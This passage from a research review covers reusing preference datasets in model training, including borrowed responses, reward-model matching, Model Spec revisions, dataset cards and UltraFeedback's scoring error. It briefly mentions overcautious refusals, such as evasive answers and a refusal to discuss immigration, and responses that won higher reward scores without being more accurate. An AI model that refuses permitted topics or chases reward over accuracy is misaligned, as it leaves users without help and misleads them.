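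A lightly trained version of Mistral 7B, from the same project as Zephyr, did clearly better with Qwen's preference pairs than with its own. Two well-tuned models did slightly better with their own pairs. Llama-3's AlpacaEval score rose from 22.6 to 46.9 with Qwen's pairs and to 48.1 with its own, while Gemma-2's rose from 47.9 to 65.8 with Qwen's pairs and to 68.4 with its own.

For Llama-3, borrowed pairs therefore gave about 95% as much improvement as its own pairs, compared with a third in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and training settings. But it suggests that UltraFeedback is of limited use to Llama-3 mainly because the dataset's responses are mediocre, and only partly because other models wrote them. If so, a well-tuned model could still learn a lot from borrowed pairs, as long as they came from a strong model.

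Preference pairs from a strong model can still work less well than a model's own. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on pairs from Athene-70B instead of Qwen, it scored only 57.2, 11 points less than with its own pairs.

Borrowed responses usually improved a well-tuned model less than its own responses did, but they rarely left it worse than it started. In the main results of *InCo-DPO*, this happened only once, when Llama-3 trained on a mixture of its own responses and Qwen's using WPO, a variant of DPO. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 21.2 to 16.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost earlier skills. WPO may also have contributed, since it gave Llama-3 poor results with other pairs too. Sun and colleagues saw a larger drop with a method called SLiC-HF, from 28.9 to 12.7 on AlpacaEval, but that happened when Llama-3 switched from borrowed pairs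 to its own.

Wang and colleagues' own method gets most of the benefit of both sources. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response, and the model in training finishes it. In one example, a model that had declined to describe an event gave a detailed account when it had to continue from "A few years ago". The new answer got a higher reward score, but it was not necessarily more accurate. The finished responses scored almost as well as Qwen's and were nearly as typical of the model in training as its own. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3 reached 50.6 on AlpacaEval and Gemma-2 reached 71.9.

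### Which tasks suit borrowed pairs

The better source also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's responses or its own, with one reward model labelling both, and then divided AlpacaEval's prompts by subject:

| Task | Advantage of the model's own pairs |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
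| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Across all prompts, these differences nearly cancelled out, with borrowed pairs scoring 27.9 and the model's own pairs 27.3. An even mixture of the two, with the same total number of pairs, scored 29.4. The mixture helped Tulu 3 8B more, which scored 20.6 with the mixture, 14.2 with borrowed pairs and 15.2 with its own. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs improved the mixture further.

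Li and Khashabi warn that they couldn't try every training setting, and differences of three points on part of a benchmark are not very reliable. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model learning mathematics needs examples of its own mistakes, while one learning to write stories can benefit from styles it wouldn't have produced. Old preference pairs about creative writing may therefore stay useful longer than old pairs about code.

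All three papers had an AI model relabel every pair, so they tested old responses with new labels and provide little evidence on whether the original labels are still right. AlpacaEval may also have favoured the borrowed pairs from UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 wrote some of those responses as well as the reference answers. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are stronger and probably resemble Llama-3 more than Zephyr, in which case UltraFeedback would help them less than their own pairs.

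### Matching the reward model to the model in training

Developers who use a reward model have to match it to the model they are training. Malik and colleagues showed this by training one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Four of the 17 runs show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's average afterwards |
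|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 and Skywork mixtures | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 mixture | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork mixture | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 and Skywork mixtures | 72.9 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward model had the highest test score of all 17, but it improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points. A Tulu-based reward model trained on the same preference data with the same settings improved it by 6.3 points, so the data can't explain the small gain. Both base models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, so even a fairly closely related base model can be a poor match for the chatbot. The Llama-based reward model was still better than the Tulu-based one at picking the best of 16 finished answers.

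Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model. This is encouraging for anyone who borrows a preference dataset, because they can train a new reward model on the same pairs whenever they change their base model, which they couldn't do with only the finished reward model.

The experiment is less informative about old responses because it did not vary them separately. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker result with Skywork data alone to its different prompts. But the Tulu 3 mixture includes the chatbot's own responses, while the Skywork mixture has other responses, so unfamiliar text may also have contributed.

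Prompts can matter independently of the responses, though. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a separate project at NVIDIA, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same model respond to both real users' prompts and synthetic ones, and had the same judge label all the pairs. Training on the real prompts gave better results on other real prompts than training on the synthetic ones did. A dataset can therefore lose some of its value when users start asking for different things, even if a developer replaces all the responses.

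Tests of reward models also consist of fixed comparisons, and they can go out of date within months. The original RewardBench came out in March 2024, and by October *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in training. Developers may have tuned their models to the test, so age isn't the only possible explanation.

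### When a developer rewrites its content rules

A developer can make existing preference labels wrong by changing its content rules, even if the model and annotators stay the same. Anthropic did this when it stopped rewarding evasive refusals. Outsiders can now see such changes more easily because frontier developers around the world have begun to publish their rules, as *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports.

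OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's published rules, as its formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, as explained in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also adjusted some default behaviours and retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

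Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through the differences between the two versions. One concerns the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. This used to be a root-level principle, which users cannot override, and it is now a user-level one, which they can. The following constructed pair, which comes from no real dataset, shows how the change could flip a label:

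| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Merge the duplicate contacts in my address book. Don't tell me about anything else you change." |
| Response A | "I merged 14 duplicates. I also renamed two of your contact groups to match." |
| Response B | "I merged 14 duplicates." |
| Chosen under the earlier version | A, because a user can't waive the principle |
| Chosen under the revised version | B, because a user can waive it, and this one did |

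This is a strict reading of both versions. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus, an AI model, thought the change made no functional difference because of what users could already do.

If the label does flip, adding a few new labels won't correct a reward model, because the old ones will still outnumber them. Anyone reusing the dataset would have to remove or relabel the old pairs, or collect more new pairs than there are old ones.

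Retiring a rule, by contrast, leaves the labels that relied on it without a current basis, but doesn't necessarily make the rejected responses better. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, said that the Model Spec gave default guidance on formatting, including the use of neat bullet points. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since dropped most of its style rules. If an annotator chose a response only because it followed the old formatting guidance, a reward model trained on that label would still favor the old style.

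The October revision would probably flip few labels. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in practice and says the absolute prohibitions are unchanged. The earlier revision, in February 2025, might have affected more everyday conversations because it embraced what OpenAI called intellectual freedom. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes this as a move from avoiding controversial topics to discussing them objectively, as long as this doesn't facilitate harm. An annotator following the older approach might choose a polite refusal to discuss immigration, which an annotator following the newer approach would reject.

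None of the eight datasets that recur in research used OpenAI's Model Spec as its labelling instructions, so revisions to the Spec didn't make correct labels wrong. Anyone reusing these datasets who wants to follow the current version would have to check the labels against it, however old they are. Labels about refusals, style and user control need the most attention, while a label that ranks working code above broken code should remain correct under almost any revision.

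### When people change their minds

People's own preferences may also drift. Someone who has used better chatbots for several years may expect more from an answer, or have tired of a style that once seemed impressive. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same people the same pairs of answers months or years later, but few studies appear to have done so.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test with a gap of only three days. Ten people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They agreed with their first choice 74% of the time when they had called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to be confident of that difference.

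Few people's values change in three days, so the test mostly measured how inconsistent people are. Any study of long-term drift has to allow for this. Suppose that everyone has a stable preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. Two reports will then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which happens to match the result. Now suppose that a tenth of those stable preferences reverse over two years. Agreement would fall only slightly:

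0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 32% = 64.4%

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, researchers would need roughly 2,700 comparisons after a short gap and another 2,700 after a long one. If they repeated an old study once and found 64% agreement, they couldn't tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

The LMArena voters studied by Chen, Zheng and Zhu grew pickier without changing which model they preferred, which is some indirect evidence that relative preferences are fairly stable. If people's standards rise but their rankings stay the same, a label that records only which response was better will stay accurate longer than one that records whether a response was good. However, different people may have been voting by the end, so the study can't show whether individuals changed.

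PRISM-X went back to the same people after two years, and training on their old labels still made a model more popular with them. But much of that benefit came from their preference for longer responses, which could easily persist even if their opinions on religion or politics changed. The participants also judged new conversations, and a model's average popularity would not show whether people had changed their minds in opposite directions.

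It is unclear how fast preferences drift, or on which subjects. PRISM would be a good dataset for studying this, because Kirk and colleagues have shown that many of its participants will take part again.

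## What do datasheets and dataset cards record, and what do they miss?

To judge whether an old label is still valid, a reuser needs to know when the annotator made it, what instructions they had, and which responses they saw. If this information is published, it is usually in a research paper and in the dataset card, the page that Hugging Face displays beside the files. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard lists of questions for dataset creators to answer.

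### What the schemes ask about labels

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modeled their datasheet on those used in electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has over fifty questions, from why a team made the dataset to who will maintain it. They recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, and they don't want software to fill in the answers, because the questions are partly meant to make creators think.

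Many of the datasheet questions apply to preference labels, but none requires the labelling instructions. Creators should supply the exact wording of any notice or consent request, yet they can complete the datasheet without quoting the instructions they gave annotators. The omission makes sense given the datasets that Gebru and colleagues had in mind. One of their two worked examples is a collection of face photographs, in which the task is to say whether two pictures show the same person. Readers can understand that label without seeing the instructions, but they need the instructions to know what "chosen" means in a preference dataset.

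In the same year, Bender and Friedman published data statements, a scheme for documenting language data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes data statements as covering details specific to language, such as the language variety and the speakers' demographics. Bender and Friedman also asked for information about the labellers, including their native language and socioeconomic position. In a preference dataset the "speaker" is often a language model, so the nearest equivalent to speaker demographics would be the model's name, version and settings.

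Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, wrote the scheme that suits preference data best, although they designed it for crowdsourced labels in general. They object to treating crowdworkers as interchangeable, and many of their questions cover matters that a datasheet leaves out:

| Topic | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No question about the wording | The precise instructions, and how the creators chose the wording |
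| Annotators | Who took part and what they earned | How the creators selected them, their backgrounds in aggregate, and whether affected communities took part |
| Disagreement | Only as a possible source of noise | Any analysis of the patterns and their causes |
| Published labels | Whether the creators saved the raw data | How individual answers relate to the final labels |
| Ageing | Collection dates and plans for updates | Which conditions or definitions, if they changed, would make the labels less useful |

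Díaz and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imaginary project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. It expects these annotators to find more tweets toxic than other people would. A reuser who read this would know that the labels were deliberately strict, which they couldn't tell from the labels alone.

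Even the precise instructions don't fully record what annotators did. Díaz and colleagues point out that crowdworkers often know little about a project's goals and assume that the client knows best. When a case is ambiguous, workers tend to guess what answer the client wants.

Over two years at Google, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022, *Data Cards*) developed a shorter format. They made 22 cards with 12 teams and settled on a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. People who used the cards told them that "known unknowns" mattered as much as known facts. For example, a reader wants to know whether information is missing because it is confidential or because nobody has it. HH-RLHF doesn't identify the annotator behind each label, and a reuser would treat that gap differently if Anthropic still had the records.

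### A datasheet for HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF makes a good test of these schemes. This table answers some of the questions in a datasheet, plus one from CrowdWorkSheets, using the paper by Bai and colleagues and Anthropic's card on Hugging Face:

| Question | Can a reuser answer it? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the team make it? | Yes | To test methods for training a helpful and harmless assistant |
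| What were the instructions? | Mostly | The paper reproduces the main screens, excerpts from the longer guidance and one Slack message, but not the daily discussion of difficult cases |
| Who made the labels? | Only in aggregate | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, with survey results for 143 of them |
| When did they make them? | Partly | The last phase took about five weeks, but the pairs have no dates |
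| Which model wrote each response? | Only by batch | Three classes of model, and the two responses in a pair could come from different ones |
| What errors are there? | Partly | Bai and colleagues describe several kinds but could not measure label quality well |
| Can users get the raw data? | No | Crowdworkers recorded how strong each preference was, but the public pairs omit it |
| Which uses are unsuitable? | Yes | Anthropic warns on the card against supervised training of chatbots on the data |

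Several of the partial answers would affect how someone used the data. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. They told workers not to reward web links that didn't work, but report that workers often preferred responses containing them. Someone who read only the instructions would expect the labels to penalise invented links, but some labels favour them.

In the final phase, Upwork workers could also edit one of the two responses. Anthropic then stored the edited version as better than the original and discarded the comparison between the two models' responses. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of that phase's data, or fewer than about 2,200 pairs. The "chosen" and "rejected" columns don't show which pairs were edited, even though the chosen response in these pairs is partly human writing and its label rests on the assumption that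 the edit was an improvement.

Missing dates matter because the workforce changed. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, but that experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations. They had workers review one another's conversations, but found agreement a poor guide to quality because people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement. The data's batches show roughly which labels came later, but merging them removes this information.

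Anthropic's card gives the clearest guidance in all this material. Anthropic intends the preference data for training reward models, and warns that supervised training of dialogue agents on it is likely to produce harmful models. Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful responses among the chosen ones, which shows why Anthropic warns against this. But their own experiment included this kind of training, because they copied the widely used procedure from the paper that introduced DPO.

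### Keeping the context with each label

PRISM, by contrast, includes much of its documentation in the data, by linking each rating to a profile of the rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, singles it out for this reason.

MultiPref, a smaller dataset, records more about how annotators made their judgments. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes 10,461 pairs, each with four annotations: two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotation includes separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, whether the overall preference was clear or slight, and how long the annotator took.

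| What a reuser can look up for one label | HH-RLHF | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator's other labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strength of preference | No | Yes, from the ratings | Yes |
| Other people's judgements of the same pair | No | No | Yes |
| Separate judgements on different criteria | No | Partly | Yes |

MultiPref records its four judgements separately, so a developer can decide later how to treat disagreements between experts and crowdworkers. The developer couldn't recover those judgements from a single merged label. *ResponseRank* used only one randomly chosen annotation per pair for training in its experiments, to imitate most preference data.

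This much detail has drawbacks. Four annotations cost more than one, and attaching a profile to every label makes it easier to identify the person who gave it. Díaz and colleagues warn dataset creators to take extra care over this risk when they publish annotators' characteristics. Anthropic avoided it by keeping its survey anonymous.

### How complete are dataset cards?

Most creators document the contents of their files much better than the process that produced them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face against the site's own template. These are the shares with full or partial content in each main section:

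| Section of the card | Cards with content |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | 68% |
| Dataset structure | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
| Dataset creation | 17% |
| Considerations for use | 9% |

Only 18% of the cards included information on who produced the source data. Hugging Face inserts the template's headings automatically, so a card can look complete at a glance even when the sections on how people labeled the data are blank.

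Popular datasets have fuller cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The datasets that developers reuse are therefore better documented than the average suggests. But a card can have text in every section without describing the annotators' instructions.

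Developers who download a reward model depend on its model card rather than a dataset card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards of various kinds and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. Even a good model card may only name the training dataset, such as UltraFeedback, so a reader would still have to find out elsewhere how the responses in that dataset were scored.

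### Licences and AI-generated labels

A licence covers what a reuser may legally do with a dataset, but not what the labels are good for. Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in commercial products, but says on the dataset card that the data are intended for research. A company that checks only the licence would find no obstacle to training a customer-service chatbot on the harmlessness labels.

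Licence information is also often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that over 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates above 50%. Pooling datasets adds to the problem. A developer who combines eight has to satisfy the licence conditions of each, and some of those conditions may have been lost when somebody reformatted the files.

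Labels from an AI model can beAffected by the model provider's terms as well as the dataset's licence. When Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the responses in UltraFeedback, OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Cui and colleagues released the dataset under the MIT licence, but that doesn't settle how far OpenAI's terms bind a developer who downloads the scores and never agreed to those terms, which remains unclear.

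Developers have handled the uncertainty differently. The chatbots Zephyr, Notus and Starling all learned from GPT-4's judgements. A comparison by Argilla, which makes data annotation software and developed Notus, lists MIT licences for Zephyr and Notus but a non-commercial licence for Starling. NVIDIA avoided part of the problem in HelpSteer3 by collecting responses only from models that permit commercial use and having people label the responses.

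### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

GPT-4 rated each response in UltraFeedback on four aspects and wrote a critique with an overall score out of 10. The developers of Zephyr used the overall score to decide which response to label as chosen. In November 2023, staff at Argilla sorted the data to look at the highest-scoring responses and noticed that many of these responses were useless. One had an overall score of 10 even though its critique was highly negative.

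dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, an issue on the software site GitHub, reported what had happened. Responses that deserved the lowest score, 1 or less, had received a high one, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. The suggested repair was to divide the score by ten, so a lost decimal point is a likely explanation. One of the affected critiques complained that the response had provided no output at all.

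To estimate the number of errors, another contributor used a program to rate how positive each critique was. About 1,800 prompts had a top response with a score of 10 but a mostly negative critique. Argilla later estimated about 2,000, or roughly 3% of the 63,967 prompts. Neither figure is exact, because the program made mistakes, such as rating the complaint about the missing output as 99% positive.

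The overall error rate was 3%, but the errors were concentrated among the highest scores. The 1,800 suspect prompts make up 18% of the roughly 10,000 prompts whose best response scored 9 or more. Within this group, higher scores went with more negative critiques (correlation −0.60). A developer who kept only the top-scoring responses to get cleaner data would therefore have raised the error rate about sixfold.

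Zephyr's developers had already trained it on the faulty scores. Argilla also names Tulu as having learned from UltraFeedback, though it doesn't say how many bad labels Tulu's training data contained. Argilla then trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, but picked the chosen response by averaging the four separate ratings:

| | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| How developers picked the chosen response | Overall score | Average of four ratings |
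| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |

Switching to the average changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. The error could account for only a small part of that, so most of the changes came from using a different definition of "better". The test results hardly changed. Many of the responses were probably close in quality, and the tests may be too coarse to detect the difference. This is mildly reassuring for reusers, since an error in a popular dataset seems to have done little measurable damage to Zephyr's average performance. The tests don't show how Zephyr behaved on the kinds of prompt where the error rewarded an empty answer.

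The comparison also shows how much a simplified copy can leave out. *Helpful or Safe?* examines the popular version of UltraFeedback that has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Whoever merges the ratings into a single preference decides, for everyone who uses the copy, which ratings should prevail when they conflict. None of the four ratings is for safety, so a response can win on all of them and still be one that a developer would not want a model to give.

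Argilla missed another problem with UltraFeedback when it trained Notus. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that the dataset contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The overlap made both Zephyr's and Notus's scores on that test unreliable.

Corrections don't automatically reach the copies and mixtures that others have already made. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a mixture of eight sources in which UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of about 796,000 pairs (43%), or more than five pairs per prompt. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, so each response can appear in three pairs, and one response wrongly scored 10 could reverse three labels. The paper's list of sources gives only the name and number of pairs for each, so a reader can't tell from it whether the UltraFeedback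 pairs came from the original scores, the corrected ones or the average of the four ratings.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage of training, including the late stages that use preference data. Companies have to name the large public datasets they used and describe the others in general terms. Preference datasets are tiny compared with the web text used to train a large model, so a company could probably comply without naming HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

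California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who offer their generative AI systems to Californians. The law counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must post a summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, when the data were collected, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. If a dataset has labels, they must also describe the types of label.

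The requirement about labels comes closest to covering the collection context, but a developer could probably satisfy it by writing "human preference between two responses". Neither law requires a company to publish its instructions to annotators or say who they were. Both place the duty to disclose on the developer of the AI system, and neither makes a dataset's creator write a datasheet. A developer who reuses a dataset can't report more about it than its creator wrote down.

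Stronger rules would meet some resistance. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet takes time and could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. When they tried early versions in two large technology companies, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the datasheet. They also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, on the advice of lawyers.

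### Does anyone read the documentation?

Better documentation would help little if reusers ignored it, and some evidence suggests that many do. The papers that Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed mostly left out Anthropic's doubts about its own data. More recent papers still describe HH-RLHF loosely. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that annotators judged the chosen response "more helpful and less harmful", although annotators judged only one of these qualities in each comparison. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) calls the dataset high-quality, but Bai and colleagues wrote that they had not used sophisticated quality controls.

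These descriptions probably did little harm, because both papers use the data to test training methods. But *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* also kept only the last 300 characters of each conversation, which can remove the request the annotator was reacting to in a long exchange. A developer who copied this step for a safety product could train a model on responses to questions it never sees.

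People may also give up on documentation because so much of it is bad. Pushkarna and colleagues held workshops with 30 experts at their company who created, used or reviewed datasets. None of the experts could name any excellent documentation, but they quickly named poor examples. Participants in other sessions complained that documents meant to provide transparency were hard to understand because they used dense technical language and assumed too much knowledge.

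The best evidence that engineers use datasheets comes from an experiment Karen Boyd published in 2021. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked with it. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. The experiment was small, and people may read more carefully when a researcher is watching than they would at work. It also didn't measure whether the engineers went on to build a safer model.

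Evidence from real use is weaker. The link Yang found between full cards and downloads could mean that good cards attract users, or that creators put more effort into cards for datasets that are already popular. As part of a separate study of 32,000 model cards, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. But more downloads don't show that people used the models more appropriately, and a card that put off unsuitable users might reduce downloads.

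Documentation can also help by changing what the creators do. Some of the teams that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues found problems in their own data while filling in the cards, such as a high proportion of unexplained unknown values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet. Such a rule would produce more datasheets, and a creator who has to write down the labelling instructions may notice that they are vague in time to fix them.

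Argilla found the error in UltraFeedback by looking at the data, not a dataset card. The dataset's creators had published GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, so anyone who read an affected row could see that the two disagreed. If they had published only the chosen and rejected responses, the bad labels would have looked like ordinary mistakes. Creators who expect reusers to skip the card can put the most important context in the data, with columns for the instruction, the annotator's ID, the date and the model behind each response. Someone preparing a copy can still delete these columns, but only deliberately.

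## Do labels still measure preferences outside the setting that produced them?

A reuser can learn from good documentation which question the annotators answered, but not whether they had a preference to report. An annotator with no opinion still has to click on something, and that click looks like any other in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have worked for years on combining labels without first checking that the labels are preferences.

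Developers usually assume that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Earlier work on hidden context questioned the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, drawing on sixty years of research into how people answer surveys.

### Four kinds of answer

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Other researchers found that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. People may also pick A over B in a direct choice but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately.

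Ghafouri and colleagues use these findings to sort labels into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, in cases where one person scored the same response more than once:

| Category | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
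| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a judgement on the spot from whatever stood out | Scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the response or the task | Scored a response that merely repeated the prompt 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator held a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Scored an AI's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it |

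A constructed preference can still be worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But someone reusing the dataset has a label from only one of those contexts. If the original interface drew attention to what makes A attractive, the data will overstate how often other people would choose it.

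They expect most annotators to have a stable preference when one response is clearly better than the other. They are concerned about labels for harder judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### What "helpful" means to different people

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. This can fail within one language as well as in translation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

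Suppose someone tells a chatbot they have just lost their job. One response explains how unemployment benefits work, another offers sympathy, and a third lists what to do this week. Three annotators might each pick a different response as the most helpful because they interpret "helpful" differently. Each would probably make the same choice again next month, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference in interpretation. A researcher would have to interview them about what they thought the question meant, or test statistically whether groups with similar overall views respond differently to particular items.

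If people disagree because they want different things, it may make sense to personalise the chatbot, but if they disagree because they read the same word differently, the developer should write a clearer question.

Labels may not suit a new setting even if the original annotators all agreed on them. Anthropic's worked examples and UltraFeedback's scoring guide can each produce consistent labels for one idea of helpfulness, but the reuser's customers may have a different idea of it.

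### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. Almost all of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In 44 of those 65, the same model wrote both responses, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points.

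The researchers sorted these 44 cases by hand and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one genuine preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes. This is partly because the researchers classed a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the content.

The results also don't support the paper's larger concern very well. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about judgements on values, but only four of the 44 cases involved values, and they classed none of those four as non-attitudes. People evidently give careless scores to greetings like "Hi there! How can I help you today?", but those scores are unlikely to do a trained model much harm.

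Most people who reuse a preference dataset can't run even this limited check, because the more widely used datasets rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM for this reason.

### Harm ratings that depend on wording

The evidence on values comes mainly from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated single prompts, so the ratings are at best indirect evidence about how people choose between two responses.

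Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For those three, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

Whether this matters for training depends on whether the differences cancel out:

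| Pair | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

About as many people substantially changed their ratings for the app as for the reactor, but the app changes went in both directions and barely moved the average. The second wording lowered the reactor's average rating by 15 points. More data would dilute random changes like those for the app, but it wouldn't remove a consistent effect of wording. With only three pairs, it is hard to tell which pattern is more typical.

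In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of animal cruelty. About 8% of ratings were clearly in the opposite direction.

### Does filtering remove real views?

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how consistent each annotator was within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme, they calculated

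inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A value near 1 means that someone's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. This is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract describes it as a shift caused by filtering. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average harmfulness rating by half the gap, about 6.6 points.

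Filtering out inconsistent annotators may have flipped the majority verdict on only about 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% given in the most quoted result. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the middle of the scale. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. If there were about 150 prompts, that figure would match all 28 changes added together, while the 17 changes from filtering out inconsistent annotators would be about 11%.

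A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't test whether people contradict themselves. Suppose two people rate the same five prompts about drugs, and that random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000:

| | Ratings | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 90, 95, 100, 95, 90 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Lenient annotator | 90, 70, 20, 10, 60 | 920 | 0.92 |

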